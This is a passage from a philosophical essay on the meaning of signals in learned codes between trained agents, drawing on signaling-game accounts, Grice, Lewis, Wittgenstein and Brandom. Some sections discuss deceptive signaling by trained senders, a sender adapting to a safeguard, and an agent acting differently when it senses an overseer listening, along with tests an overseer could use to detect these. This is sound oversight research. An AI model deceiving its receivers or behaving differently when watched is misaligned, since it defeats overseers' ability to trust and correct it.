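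The signal's informational content is ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩, which rules nothing out and so yields no statement that could be false. Since some low-quality males don't signal, fewer than half of all males are high quality. Without signals, the females would therefore do best to refuse everyone, which gives a baseline of 1 for both sexes. When a high-quality male signals, he and the female both average more than 1, but when a low-quality male signals, the female averages only 0.5. The signal's functional content is thus ⟨1, 0⟩, or "high quality", so a low-quality male's signal is false. Shea and colleagues call it deception if the female accepts him and attempted deception if she does not.

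Skyrms and Barrett apply the same calculation to the fireflies. The sender may be a *Photinus* ready to mate, a *Photuris* ready to eat, or a firefly of either genus that is not interested and gives no flash. They assume that males approach only when they see a flash. A flash that brings a male closer benefits the sender whether she wants to mate or to eat, but benefits the male only if she wants to mate. The flash therefore means "*Photinus*, ready to mate", and it is false whenever a *Photuris* produces it, however often that happens.

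This result requires a state in which both parties gain. Shea and colleagues also discuss a game in which the sender gains from a signal only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2. The signal then has a separate functional content for each agent and no shared one. One could treat "state 1 or state 2" as a single state in which both gain, but Shea and colleagues have no rule for when this is legitimate.

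### Meaning at the nearest separating equilibrium

Birch treats a separating equilibrium, in which each state has its own signal, as ideal communication. He proposes that a signal's propositional content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behavior. If the game has no separating equilibrium, he looks for the smallest change to the game that would create one. A signal can be false because the sender may send it in a state that it would rule out at that equilibrium.

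His main example is the Philip Sidney game, named after a poet who, according to legend, was dying when he gave his water to another soldier. A sender, who is either healthy or needy, can ask a donor for water. Asking costs the sender c, and giving the water costs the donor d. The water is worth a to a needy sender and b to a healthy one, where a is greater than b. The two players are related to degree r, so the donor's loss also reduces the sender's payoff by rd. Honest signaling, in which only needy senders ask, requires b ≤ c + rd ≤ a, so that asking is worthwhile for needy senders but not for healthy ones.

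If c + rd is less than b, healthy senders also have an incentive to ask. A mixed equilibrium can then exist in which needy senders always ask, healthy ones sometimes do, and the donor grants only some requests, so a request no longer rules out either state. A somewhat higher cost of asking would remove the healthy senders' incentive. Birch argues that, for biologically plausible values, the nearest separating equilibrium is usually the one in which only needy senders ask. The request therefore means "I am needy", and it is false when a healthy sender makes it.

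Birch prefers this to an account based on function for two reasons. A sender that deceives a receiver may be functioning properly, so falsehood can't always be malfunction. And natural selection seldom favors a signal for ruling out a state completely, because a receiver needs only a sufficient change in the probabilities. Birch aims these objections at theories on which signals have the function of carrying information. They are weaker against functional content, which depends on where the agents gain from the receiver's response and does not treat the low-quality male as defective.

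Birch's own account gives no clear answer for the leak-and-filter code. With only two signals for three states, the game has no separating equilibrium. A third signal would create several, because the monitoring unit could keep M1 for leaks and use the new signal for blocked filters, or the reverse. Birch discusses the same problem in a game with 100 states and 99 signals, and admits that it would be too strict to say those signals have no content.

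Birch considers treating states that share a signal as a single state. M1 would then mean "leak or blocked filter", but if states can be merged freely, almost any code becomes a separating equilibrium. Birch calls this the partition problem and has no solution to it. One possibility he mentions is to merge two states only if each act has the same payoff in both. A leak and a blocked filter would then remain separate, since throttling is useless for one and best for the other.

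### Meaning in contexts of common interest

Skyrms and Barrett define a signal's content by its use in situations where sender and receiver want the same thing. They separate what the sender observes from the context of the interaction, which determines whether the agents' interests agree. If we consider only the contexts of common interest, the game is essentially one of Lewis's, and a signal's content is whatever it indicates at that game's equilibrium. A street vendor who calls a plastic handbag a genuine Louis Vuitton says something false, because the name gets its meaning from honest uses, even if vendors like him account for most uses.

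The receiver may or may not know the context. Someone buying a used car knows that the seller's interests differ from their own and can discount the claims. A male firefly can't tell which kind of female has flashed, so it can be deceived. Behavior in the honest contexts may also be imperfect, for instance when villagers respond less reliably to cries of "wolf". For such cases, Skyrms and Barrett borrow Birch's idea that if behavior is close to an equilibrium, the signal's content is what it would indicate at that equilibrium. They make no claim about meaning where there are no contexts of common interest, or where behavior in those contexts does not approach an equilibrium.

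The monitoring unit and the control unit always earn the same amount, so every round is a context of common interest. On this account, M1 means "leak or blocked filter", so it is true for a blocked filter and false in the rare case of overheating. Most people would probably say the same. Under functional content, M1 is false in both cases, at least with the original payoffs.

### A signal on which the accounts disagree

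Skyrms and Barrett compare the accounts using a game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, with a different act right for each state. The sender sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3, it sends signal 2 in 1 percent of cases and signal 3 in 99 percent. After signal 1, the receiver performs the act for state 1 99 percent of the time and the act for state 2 1 percent of the time. After signal 2 or signal 3, it always performs the act for state 3.

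Skyrms and Barrett argue that the separating equilibrium nearest to this behavior pairs each signal with the state of the same number. Reaching it requires changing little besides the use of signal 2, which the sender rarely sends. Birch's account then implies that signal 2 means "state 2". Every actual use of the signal would therefore be false, because the sender never sends it in state 2. Skyrms and Barrett take signal 2 to mean "state 3", because the agents already have common interests and the signal indicates state 3 in their current practice. Functional content gives the same result.

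They also say that Shea and colleagues would agree that signal 1 means "state 1 or state 2", but this is wrong with these percentages. The baseline is one third, since a fixed act is right in one state out of three. In state 2, signal 1 leads to the right act only 1 percent of the time, which is below the baseline, so its functional content is "state 1" alone. The table below summarizes the results, using Skyrms and Barrett's interpretation of Birch's account.

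| Account | M1 in the leak-and-filter code | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shea and colleagues | Leak | State 1 | State 3 |
| Birch | No clear answer | State 1 | State 2 |
| Skyrms and Barrett | Leak or blocked filter | State 1 or state 2 | State 3 |

Birch could resist part of this. He leaves open whether "nearest" means the smallest change in behavior, the shortest time to reach the equilibrium or something else, and suggests that content may be indeterminate when these measures disagree. But the difficulty remains, because the nearest equilibrium may be far from anything the agents do. An overseer who sees signal 2 can be certain of state 3, and someone who relied on the translation "state 2" would be wrong every time.

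The agents behave the same way in every row of the table, but the accounts judge that behavior by different standards. Calling a signal false requires comparing its actual use with some standard, which may come from the payoffs that sustain the code, an ideal version of the code, or the code's cooperative uses. Skyrms and Barrett doubt that there has to be one right account. Still, a report that a signal was false is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know which standard was applied.

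### Reports and instructions

Reports can be true or false. If M1 is instead an instruction to patch, sending it for a blocked filter may be poor advice, but it isn't false. The fixed rules of the leak-and-filter game allow M1 to be described as either a report or an instruction. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, likewise finds that the meanings evolved in Lewis's games seem to be hybrids of assertion and directive.

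Huttegger adds structure to the game so that instructions and reports can be told apart. Each agent chooses whether to deliberate, by which he means any processing of information that leads to an output such as a decision. In one state, the pair earns a payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once. In the other state, it earns a payoff only if these roles are reversed. Lewis's test then classifies the signal as an instruction in the first state and a report in the second. Huttegger suggests that this distinction fits the alarm calls of the California ground squirrel. Squirrels sometimes give the call for birds of prey when a ground predator is already close, and the call for ground predators when a bird is still far away. The calls may therefore distinguish "act now" from "there is a predator about" better than they distinguish between kinds of predator.

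Kevin Zollman uses information instead of deliberation to distinguish reports from instructions. In his game, which Chen (2025) describes in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, one sender communicates with two receivers who have to perform different acts. If the sender transmits the same signal to both, the signal identifies the state but not an act, because each receiver responds to it differently, and Zollman classifies it as a report. If the sender transmits a different signal to each, and both receivers respond to a given signal in the same way, the signal identifies the act but not the state, and he classifies it as an instruction.

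By Zollman's test, M1 is an instruction, because it makes patching certain but leaves even odds between a leak and a blocked filter. M2 identifies both the state and the act, so it is neither purely a report nor purely an instruction. But the classification of M1 depends on how the states are divided. If "leak or blocked filter" counts as a single state, M1 also identifies both the state and the act.

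Chen's own game has messages of two symbols. One symbol reports part of the state, and the other shows whether the receiver can choose an act from that report alone or must also check something only it can observe. Chen interprets the second symbol as distinguishing instructions from reports, but accepts that one could also read it as a further report about the state. An overseer of trained networks may face the same ambiguity when one symbol in a message changes how the receiver uses the rest.

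### Which selection process counts for a trained agent

Functional content depends on the process that keeps a code in place. For a trained agent, this could be the original training reward, a later round of fine-tuning, or whatever leads people to keep using the system. The accounts above come from work on evolution and simple learning, so applying them to trained agents is an inference.

Suppose engineers train the two units with the original payoffs, then continue training with a reward of 5 for patching a blocked filter, and the code doesn't change. If function depends on why the code first arose, M1 still means "leak". But as Skyrms and Barrett explain, Godfrey-Smith asked what maintains a signal instead of Millikan's question of why it evolved, partly because signals can change their meaning over time. On that view, M1 now means "leak or blocked filter", so sending it for a blocked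 filter would no longer be false.

Deployment raises a further problem, because engineers often stop updating a network's weights beforehand. Suppose better seals have eliminated leaks by then, so that M1 occurs only with blocked filters. An overseer who records the signals would conclude that M1 means "blocked filter". By the functional content it had in training, M1 means "leak" and is false every time. If only current selection counts, M1 has no functional content, because nothing is adjusting the rules any more and the code is no longer an equilibrium, since the receiver would do better to throttle. Operators arguably still select the system by deciding whether to keep it, but then its function depends on their reasons, which may have little to do with the training reward.

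A model by Skyrms and Barrett shows how a change of reward can produce lies. It was inspired by capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give false alarm calls near food. These calls make nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40 percent of the time. In the first stage of the model, a sender and a receiver learn by reinforcement to signal whether there is a predator. In the second stage, the sender gains a module that can replace the signal for "no predator" with the alarm. In the quarter of rounds when there is no predator and the sender has an opportunity to deceive, the sender is rewarded if the receiver flees, and the receiver is rewarded if it stays.

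In simulations, the module typically learned to lie in just these situations, and its lies succeeded about 90 percent of the time. The code from the first stage usually survived. Even if the sender lies at every opportunity, two thirds of alarms still come with a predator, so the receiver has good reason to keep fleeing. When opportunities to deceive were much more common, the lies eventually undermined the signals' meanings.

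An overseer who began recording in the second stage would find only that a predator is more likely when there is an alarm. To identify a third of the alarms as lies, the overseer would have to know that the agents' interests align in some rounds and conflict in others. In the usual experiments with neural networks, sender and receiver get the same reward throughout training. By Skyrms and Barrett's standard, training is therefore a natural source for a signal's meaning, and later situations in which the agents' rewards differ are the places to look for deception.

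A complete record of signals, states, acts and rewards would not be enough to calculate functional content. In the leak-and-filter code, the receiver never shuts the machine down during a leak, so the record doesn't include the reward for that act, which is 2. If that reward were 0, always shutting down would earn 3.33 on average, and the baseline would be 3.67, from always patching or always throttling. Patching a blocked filter would then be slightly better than the baseline, so M1 would mean "leak or blocked filter" instead of "leak". The overseer would have to get the missing reward from the engineers who designed the rewards, or from a test in which someone shuts down a leaking machine.

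## What a sender means: Grice's account applied to trained agents

Functional content depends on what keeps a code in use, so a firefly's flash can have it whether or not fireflies intend anything. But when people ask "What do you mean?", they usually want to know what the speaker was trying to get across. Paul Grice based his account of meaning on such intentions. An overseer who adopts his account has to find out what, if anything, the monitoring unit is trying to achieve by sending M1.

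### Natural and non-natural meaning

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, starts from two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. He calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural, and gives several tests for telling them apart. One is that we can say the rings mean the bus is full but the conductor has made a mistake, whereas we can't say the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. Another is that the rings' meaning implies that somebody, namely the conductor, meant that the bus was full, or at least should have, while nobody means anything by the spots.

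These tests give mixed results for M1. If M1 can be false, as the accounts of functional and propositional content allow, it is like the bell in that respect, but it doesn't follow that anybody meant anything by it. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, give an example from nature. The bright skin of some tree frogs is a signal that they are toxic, because natural selection designed it to convey this. If a harmless mutant has the same coloring, we can say that its color means it is toxic even though it isn't, and no frog intended anything. Green and Michel also count artifacts as signals if they are designed to convey information. If training is a kind of design, M1 is a signal that can be false, and the remaining question is whether the monitoring unit means anything by it.

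Grice denied that learned tendencies are enough to give a sign meaning. C. L. Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that a sign has meaning if speakers with a certain attitude tend to produce it and it tends to produce an attitude in an audience, both as a result of conditioning. This nearly describes two agents that have learned a code from reward. Grice's counterexample is a tail coat. People tend to put one on when they are about to go to a dance, and anyone who sees them do so tends to conclude that they are going to one. Both tendencies are learned, but putting on a tail coat isn't a way of saying that one is going to a dance. Stevenson's theory could exclude the tail coat by requiring that the conditioning come from use in communication, but then it would be circular.

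A signaling game suggests a way to avoid the circle. The monitoring unit uses M1 because of how the control unit responded to it in training, whereas people wear tail coats for reasons other than what onlookers will conclude. Functional accounts rely on this difference. But Grice also objected that a theory of tendencies gives at best the standard meaning of a sign, not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. He was inclined to think that the speaker's meaning is more basic.

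### Getting an effect through recognition

Grice's definition of speaker meaning has three clauses. A sender means something by a signal if the sender intends:

1. the signal to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief or an action;
2. the audience to recognize this intention; and
3. this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding in the intended way.

Suppose someone leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect that man. He intends to produce a belief but hides the intention, so he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but he doesn't mean this by presenting the head, because it would convince her whatever he intended. Grice draws the same contrast between showing a man a photograph of his wife's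 familiarity with someone else and drawing him a picture of it. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident. He learns something from the drawing only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle.

The requirement that recognition be a reason also excludes cases where recognition is only a cause. Grice imagines a person who blushes whenever he recognizes that a special grunt is meant to make him blush. The grunt wouldn't mean anything, because recognizing the intention gives him no reason to blush. The intended effect has to be something the audience can control. The control unit's patching seems to fail this condition, since the unit patches whenever M1 arrives. A sender that knew this could intend M1 to cause patching, but not to give the control unit a reason to patch.

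If the monitoring unit did have the right intentions, Grice's account could settle whether M1 is a report or an instruction. He counts only a speaker's primary intention. If I give someone information in order to get them to do something, my words mean the information and not the act. M1 would be a report if the sender aimed to make the receiver believe there was a leak or a blocked filter, and relied on that belief to bring about the patching. It would be an instruction if the sender aimed directly at the patching. Both senders could follow exactly the same rule, so an overseer couldn't use a record of states, signals and acts to tell them apart.

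### From Lewis's conventions to speaker meaning

In *Convention*, Lewis argued that signaling by convention is a case of non-natural meaning in Grice's sense. For example, the sexton hangs one lantern because he wants Paul Revere to prepare for an attack by land, and he expects this to work because Revere knows the plan and will recognize what the lantern is for. Revere has a reason to prepare only because he takes the sexton to be following the plan. Each knows these things about the other, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The reasons the sexton could give for his choice contain Grice's three intentions, even if he never rehearses them.

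The derivation depends on what the two men know. *David Lewis on Convention* (Lepore and Stone) explains that Lewis's ideal case requires common knowledge that people follow a regularity, that they expect each other to follow it, that it solves their coordination problem, and that a different regularity would also have solved it. Lewis revised his account of meaning in 1975. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008) lists the revised account's conditions, which include that people believe the regularities hold and that expecting them to continue gives people a good reason to conform.

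Lewis derived the sexton's intentions from the sexton's reasons for signaling to Revere as he did. Trained agents can reach the same equilibrium and coordinate just as well, but rewards take the place of those reasons, so Lewis's argument doesn't show that a trained sender means anything.

The leak-and-filter code might still be a convention, even though the sender means nothing by its signals. Lepore and Stone contrast conventions with the dance honeybees use to indicate where nectar is. An individual bee may have little alternative to dancing as it does, so the dance doesn't seem to fit Lewis's account. But the monitoring unit could have learned to use M2 for leaks instead. It doesn't know that the control unit conforms to the code, but if Stotts is right to argue in *Conventions without knowledge of conformity* that requiring such knowledge wrongly excludes some paradigmatic conventions,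 the code may still qualify.

### The argument against speaker meaning in trained agents

On Grice's account, a sender means something by a signal only if it has the intentions Grice describes. A reward-trained mapping from states to signals doesn't supply those intentions. On this account, simple trained agents therefore mean nothing by their signals, and an overseer has no speaker meaning to understand.

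*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) sets out a similar argument for the stronger conclusion that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless. That conclusion also requires assuming that words have no meaning unless a speaker has communicative intentions. Without that assumption, M1 can lack speaker meaning and still carry information and have functional content. Mallory also distinguishes the meaning of outputs from what a network represents internally. A parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech is meaningless.

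The premise about reward seems correct for the leak-and-filter code. Green and Michel distinguish machines that have only functions, such as levers, from machines that pursue goals, such as robot vacuum cleaners, which keep adjusting their behavior until they reach the goal. Having an objective also requires a mental representation of how the world should be changed. After training, the monitoring unit doesn't even pursue a goal, because it does nothing about it if the control unit fails to patch after M1. The training procedure did respond to such failures, but it is not the sender.

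The engineers' intentions can't explain why M1 and M2 differ in meaning. Grice considers traffic lights, where a change to red means that traffic is to stop. Although it would be odd to say that the city corporation meant this by the change, he still thought that there was some reference to somebody's intentions. In that case, someone chose red for "stop". The engineers chose the rewards, but nobody chose M1 for leaks, and the engineers would have been equally satisfied with a code that swapped the two signals.

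Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, look for the meaning of an AI system's output outside the system, for example in its causal history. They imagine a neural network that its designers trained to match credit scores given by human assessors. When it gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550, she asks what the number means and what makes it mean that. The network's history leads back to people who were judging creditworthiness, whereas the monitoring unit's history contains only states, signals, acts and payoffs. These may give M1 a content, but not one inherited from what a person meant.

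### Communication with weaker intentions

One response to the argument is that Grice asks for too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* lists psychological implausibility among the objections to his theory, since people don't seem to form such layered intentions whenever they speak. Grice anticipated part of this objection. He said that conscious plans are comparatively rare, and that we usually judge what people intend from normal usage and context, as when we assume that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump.

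In *The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy*, Bennett combines Grice's theory with Lewis's. He requires only that speakers rely on the audience recognizing their intention, not that they intend this recognition to produce its effect. This is less demanding, but the speaker still needs an intention for the audience to recognize. Green and Michel adopt Armstrong's 1971 proposal to replace intentions with objectives. A person can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it. Green and Michel also prefer objectives because some kinds of intention seem to involve consciousness, and objectives need not.

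Green and Michel then argue that some speech acts don't even require an objective about recognition. A tax official who writes to tell someone they owe $198 can warn them on behalf of the state, as long as the official has the authority and stays within the state's commitments. Green and Michel imagine robot police officers that monitor traffic, question drivers and decide whether to fine them. They argue that these robots could make assertions and give warnings as proxies for the police department. They claim only that such robots are technologically possible, not that anyone has built one.

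This doesn't help much with a learned code. The robots use a language whose sentences already have meanings, and they speak for an institution that has commitments, whereas M1 had no meaning before training and nobody has taken responsibility for it. The engineers could change that by publishing the decoding table and promising customers that M1 will count as a report of a leak or a blocked filter. People would then be answerable for what M1 means, but that meaning would come from the promise, not from training.

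A defender of Grice can also reply that the weaker accounts describe something other than telling. Nickel (2013) argues in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* that systems that generate language are "speech actants" to a substantial degree and can simulate speaker meaning. Green and Michel object that one can't partly assert or partly promise something. Their objection matters less to an overseer, who can ask separately whether a sender aims at an effect, whether it tracks what the receiver knows, and whether it relies on being understood.

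### Senders that model their receivers

The other response is that some trained agents do have communicative intentions. *Machine Intentions* restates the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's argument against this, which was meant to show that machines cannot be agents even in principle. She argued that agents must be able to form intentions, that this requires a first-person perspective that can't be reduced to anything else, and that machines lack one. Anyone who accepts objectives in place of intentions can reject her requirement of a first-person perspective.

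Suppose the monitoring unit has a component that predicts how the control unit will respond to each signal, and the unit sends the signal with the best predicted result. This still falls short of Grice's definition, because the monitoring unit treats the control unit as a mechanism. Grice describes someone who gets rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a banknote out of the window. The host correctly predicts that the visitor will go after the money, but he doesn't tell the visitor anything. To meet Grice's conditions, the monitoring unit would also have to represent the control unit as working out what the signal was for, and choose the signal partly because the control unit would work this out.

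According to Green and Michel, we are justified in attributing beliefs and objectives to a machine if the best explanation of its behavior requires them. The machine must also be complex enough for us to credit it with the relevant concepts, and able to infer, for example, that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup. This standard excludes the original monitoring unit, because two rules explain everything it does. A skeptic could say that we can always explain a network's behavior without beliefs or objectives, since its weights determine its outputs. Green and Michel answer the same objection about human brains by saying that explanations in terms of beliefs are usually much simpler.

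Language-model agents are a harder case. The two copies of a commercial model that play Lewis's game reason in words about earlier rounds, and such an agent could write that it will choose a signal because its partner will understand why. Grice thought that an explicit plan is strong but not conclusive evidence of the corresponding intention. Someone may plan to throw a letter away and then post it. An overseer could check whether the written plan guides the agent by changing the plan and seeing whether the signal changes. In 2023, Mallory saw little reason to credit the chatbots of the time with communicative intentions, but allowed that later systems might have them.

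Mallory thinks that people who talk to chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe, which can still give them knowledge. For example, we can learn where Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot and hearing that the town is on the arch. An overseer could likewise say that the monitoring unit is "telling" the control unit about a leak without believing that it really is. This is harmless unless the overseer uses it to predict what the monitoring unit will do, because people who tell each other things normally consider what their listeners know, and the unit may not.

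### Testing whether the sender takes account of the receiver

An overseer can test for this by changing the receiver while keeping the machine's state fixed. In the original game, the monitoring unit's only input is the state, so it will send M1 during a leak whatever the control unit knows. A fair test has to give the sender evidence about the receiver and a reason to act on it.

Suppose the control unit sometimes has its own reading of the state, the monitoring unit can see when it does, and each transmission carries a small penalty. A monitoring unit whose goal is to inform the control unit can avoid the penalty by staying silent when the control unit already has a reading. The overseer should compare rounds with and without that reading in which the machine is in the same state, because silence might otherwise just be a third signal in the code.

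In another version, engineers install a control unit that has learned the opposite code. The pair does badly if the sender keeps its rule and as well as before if the sender swaps its signals, but how the sender comes to swap them matters more than whether it does.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The sender never adjusts | A fixed rule explains its signals | It may have a reason to report regardless, like a guard who must log every alarm |
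| It stays silent only on a cue used in training | The cue is part of its rule | Whether it represents what the receiver knows |
| It stays silent on new kinds of evidence that the receiver knows | It keeps track of what the receiver knows | Whether it wants the receiver to recognize its aim |
| It swaps its signals after many failed rounds | It learns from reward | Whether it has any model of the receiver |
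| It swaps them at once, after observing the new receiver with another sender | It predicts how the receiver will respond | Whether it expects recognition to play a part |

None of these results establishes the third clause of Grice's definition. The difference between the photograph and the drawing suggests a further test. Suppose the control unit ignores any signal that it takes to be a random transmission from a line check. A sender that relies on recognition should expect M1 to fail during a line check and should show that the signal is genuine, for example by repeating it in an unusual pattern. But if training included line checks, the sender may only have learned that repetition works. The result would be stronger evidence if the sender did this in the first line check it encountered and also dealt with other unfamiliar kinds of misunderstanding.

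### Deceiving on purpose

As Godfrey-Smith describes such cases, a firefly's flash can be deceptive without any intention, because of how it affects both sender and receiver. Intended deception requires the sender to aim to mislead someone, but it doesn't always involve speaker meaning. The person who plants the handkerchief deceives the detective without telling him anything. A liar does mean something, because he wants the audience to recognize that he intends them to believe him, and he hides only that he doesn't believe what he says.

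Suppose the operators begin to reward the monitoring unit for every shutdown, and it starts to send M2 during leaks. The control unit shuts the machine down and earns 2 instead of the 7 it would get from patching. If M2 still means "overheating", the signal is false, benefits the sender and harms the receiver. But the reward may have made M2 more frequent without the monitoring unit having any goal. Or the monitoring unit may send M2 because it predicts a shutdown. Even then, it needn't intend to create a false belief, and the control unit may not have beliefs at all.

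The overseer can distinguish some of these possibilities by giving the control unit a leak detector and telling the monitoring unit about it. A sender with a fixed habit will keep sending M2 during leaks until further training changes it. A sender that chooses M2 for its effect may stop, or may send it only during leaks that the detector misses. Both senders are deceptive by a functional standard, but the second could adapt to a safeguard as soon as it learned of it.

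Insincerity also bears on whether machines can assert anything. Mallory cites Bernard Williams, who argued that a speaker can assert something sincerely only if it could also choose to be insincere. Green and Michel reply that their robot police officers could lie. They imagine designers who program the robots to insist, in a random 25 percent of cases, that a driver was speeding, whether or not the robots believe it. They define lying as asserting what one doesn't believe, with or without an intention to deceive. The example may show that a machine can lie, but not that it can choose to, since the designers chose the policy and a random generator picks the occasions.

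### Overhearing a signal

Speaker meaning involves an audience, and the overseer is not the audience for the monitoring unit's signals. If the monitoring unit relies on anyone to recognize its intention, it relies on the control unit. An overseer who hears M1 and orders a filter treats the signal as evidence, as a doctor treats spots as evidence of measles. The overseer can do this well without knowing whether the monitoring unit intends anything.

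To recover the sender's intention, the overseer would have to find out whom the signal is for, what the sender thinks the receiver already knows, what effect the sender wants, and how it expects the receiver's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. The same M1 could inform a control unit that hasn't detected the leak or remind one that has, but the decoding table has a single row for both uses.

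Grice thought that we judge what speakers intend much as we judge what people intend by other actions. We assume they mean what people normally mean by an expression unless we have good reason to think otherwise, and when in doubt, we ask which interpretation fits their evident purposes. An overseer can likewise treat the learned code as normal usage and look for the sender's purposes in what it does when a signal fails. Knowing the training reward helps but is not enough, because the engineers used the reward to shape the sender, and the sender need not represent it as a goal.

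An overseer can ask a language-model agent what it meant, as we sometimes ask people, but can't ask the monitoring unit. Grice noticed that in difficult cases, as when a philosopher has to explain an obscure passage of their own, the answer is less a memory than a decision about how to take the words. An agent's explanation of its signal could also be a decision, made only when the overseer asks. Asking also lets the agent know that someone is listening, so it may then choose its signals partly for their effect on the overseer. The overseer could check for this by comparing those signals with ones from rounds in which the agent had no sign of being overheard.

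## Meaning as use and as role in inference

Even if the monitoring unit intends nothing by M1, the two units use M1 to keep the machine running. Some philosophers think that a signal's meaning is its use in an activity of this kind. Others think that meaning depends specifically on use in reasoning. The two views differ on M1, which has a use in running the machine but no obvious role in reasoning. They are easy to confuse because drawing a conclusion from a sentence is one way of using it.

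### Use in a shared activity

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) opens with a passage from Augustine, who describes learning to speak by noticing which objects his elders moved towards as they named them. Hertzberg, in *Language Games and Private Language*, calls this the Augustinian picture. A decoding table that pairs signals with states fits this picture well.

Wittgenstein then imagines a language simple enough for Augustine's description to be right. A builder calls out "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings a stone of that shape. Wittgenstein remarks that even here, the same pairing of words with stones could have led to a quite different understanding with different training. An assistant might have learned to break a slab on hearing "slab". Zubek and colleagues think that signaling games fit Wittgenstein's approach. They treat the builder as the sender,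 the assistant as the receiver, and bringing the right stone as success.

Wittgenstein also says that the report "five slabs" differs from the order "five slabs" in the part the words play in the activity. In the leak-and-filter game, M1 plays only one part, so nothing in its use makes it a report rather than an order. If the control unit sometimes only had to log the fault, M1 would also have a use that looks more like a report.

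Paul Horwich's *Meaning* (1998) turns the idea that meaning is use into a theory about dispositions. For each word, Horwich looks for the basic regularity that explains everything else people do with it. For "red", this is roughly the tendency to call a surface red when it is clearly red. He describes these regularities in terms of the sentences people accept, so applying the theory to M1 stretches it, because neither unit accepts or rejects M1. The nearest equivalent to such a regularity is the pair of rules that make up the learned code.

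This theory can explain some mistakes. Suppose a loose wire sometimes causes M1 to go out when the machine is overheating. The wire explains those mistakes, and the basic regularity still connects M1 with leaks and blocked filters. But if training produced a rule that selects M1 in one of every hundred cases of overheating, the mistakes are part of the regularity. To tell the two cases apart, an overseer would need to know how the mistakes arise, which a record of states and signals doesn't include.

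Use is also more than correlation, since a control unit that relies on its own temperature sensor doesn't use M1, even if its actions correlate with M1. Dispositions cover cases that have never come up. The monitoring unit may be disposed to send one of its signals if the machine leaks and overheats at the same time, even if this has never happened. On Horwich's approach, that disposition can be part of the signal's use.

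### Moves from word to word

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (dated to 1954 by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*), Wilfrid Sellars compared speaking a language to playing a game with three kinds of step. The table below compares a mechanic's use of the word "leak" with the use of M1.

| Step | "Leak" | M1 |
|---|---|---|
| From observation to word | The mechanic sees oil dripping and says "There's a leak" | The monitoring unit detects a leak or a blocked filter and sends M1 |
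| From word to word | "There's a leak, so the oil level will fall" | None |
| From word to action | The mechanic says "I'll patch it" and does so | The control unit patches |

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars does not clearly explain what these moves and transitions are. This matters for trained networks because they perform many computations between an observation and a signal. Without a clear account of what makes a step a move in the game and not just a cause, an overseer can't tell whether any of those computations fills the gap in the table.

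Robert Brandom developed Sellars's approach in *Making It Explicit* (1994). For Brandom, people who assert something take on a commitment that others may ask them to justify, and they are entitled to the commitment if they can justify it. The content of a claim depends on what would entitle someone to it, what else it commits them to, and which other claims it is incompatible with. The dripping oil entitles the mechanic to say there is a leak. The mechanic is then also committed to the claim that the oil level is falling, and is not entitled to add that the machine is perfectly sealed.

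### The parrot and the thermostat

Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable. Iron also responds reliably to moisture, by rusting, but nobody thinks it has the concept of moisture. According to Brandom, the parrot lacks a practical grasp of what its words imply. It doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to say that the thing is colored, or as ruling out that it is green. Neither unit treats M1 as a reason for or against any other signal, so by this argument M1 has no conceptual content.

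The comparison with rust is the weakest part of the argument as applied to M1, because the monitoring unit learned to send M1 from the control unit's responses, and rust involves no such learning. The thermostat is a closer match, since one part registers the temperature and another switches on the heating. But a history of successful responses doesn't supply the missing inferences.

A defender of the use view can reply that a simple use is still a meaning. Wittgenstein suggests that someone who responds correctly to the call "slab" understands it, and he asks us to think of the builders' calls as a complete language. In a 1960 paper on the builders, his student Rush Rhees objected that people who used words only to fetch stones on a building site would not really be speaking. He argued that words get their sense partly from what people say with them elsewhere, for example when they discuss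 the job at home. His objection is close to Brandom's, but it concerns conversation more than rules of inference.

The dispute is partly about the word "meaning". Brandom can accept that M1 is a signal with a function, and a follower of Wittgenstein can accept that M1 doesn't express a concept. But the dispute still matters for how far an overseer can trust a translation. Someone who knows that there is a leak or a blocked filter, and then finds that the filter is clear, can conclude that there is a leak. The control unit can't draw this conclusion, because it has no way to receive the information that the filter is clear. "Leak or blocked filter" correctly lists the states in which the monitoring unit sends M1, but it wrongly suggests that the control unit can use M1 in this kind of reasoning.

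M1 and M2 also lack the incompatibility that the translations suggest. An overseer knows that the two signals can't both be correct in the same round, since only one state can occur. Neither unit has learned this, because the monitoring unit only sends one signal at a time. If engineers sent both signals at once, the control unit might patch, shut down or do something else, but it hasn't been trained to treat the combination as an error.

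### Putting two reports together

Adding a second sender lets the receiver combine two signals. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes a game with four states, each with a different right act. One sender can see only whether the state is in {S1, S2} or {S3, S4}, and sends red or green. The other can see only whether it is in {S1, S3} or {S2, S4}, and sends blue or yellow. The receiver gets both signals.

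| | Blue: S1 or S3 | Yellow: S2 or S4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Red: S1 or S2** | S1, so act 1 | S2, so act 2 |
| **Green: S3 or S4** | S3, so act 3 | S4, so act 4 |

If the states are equally likely, red carries one bit of information about the state, and red and blue together carry two, which is enough to identify S1. Codes that always lead to the right act are the only strict equilibria of the game. They can evolve but aren't certain to.

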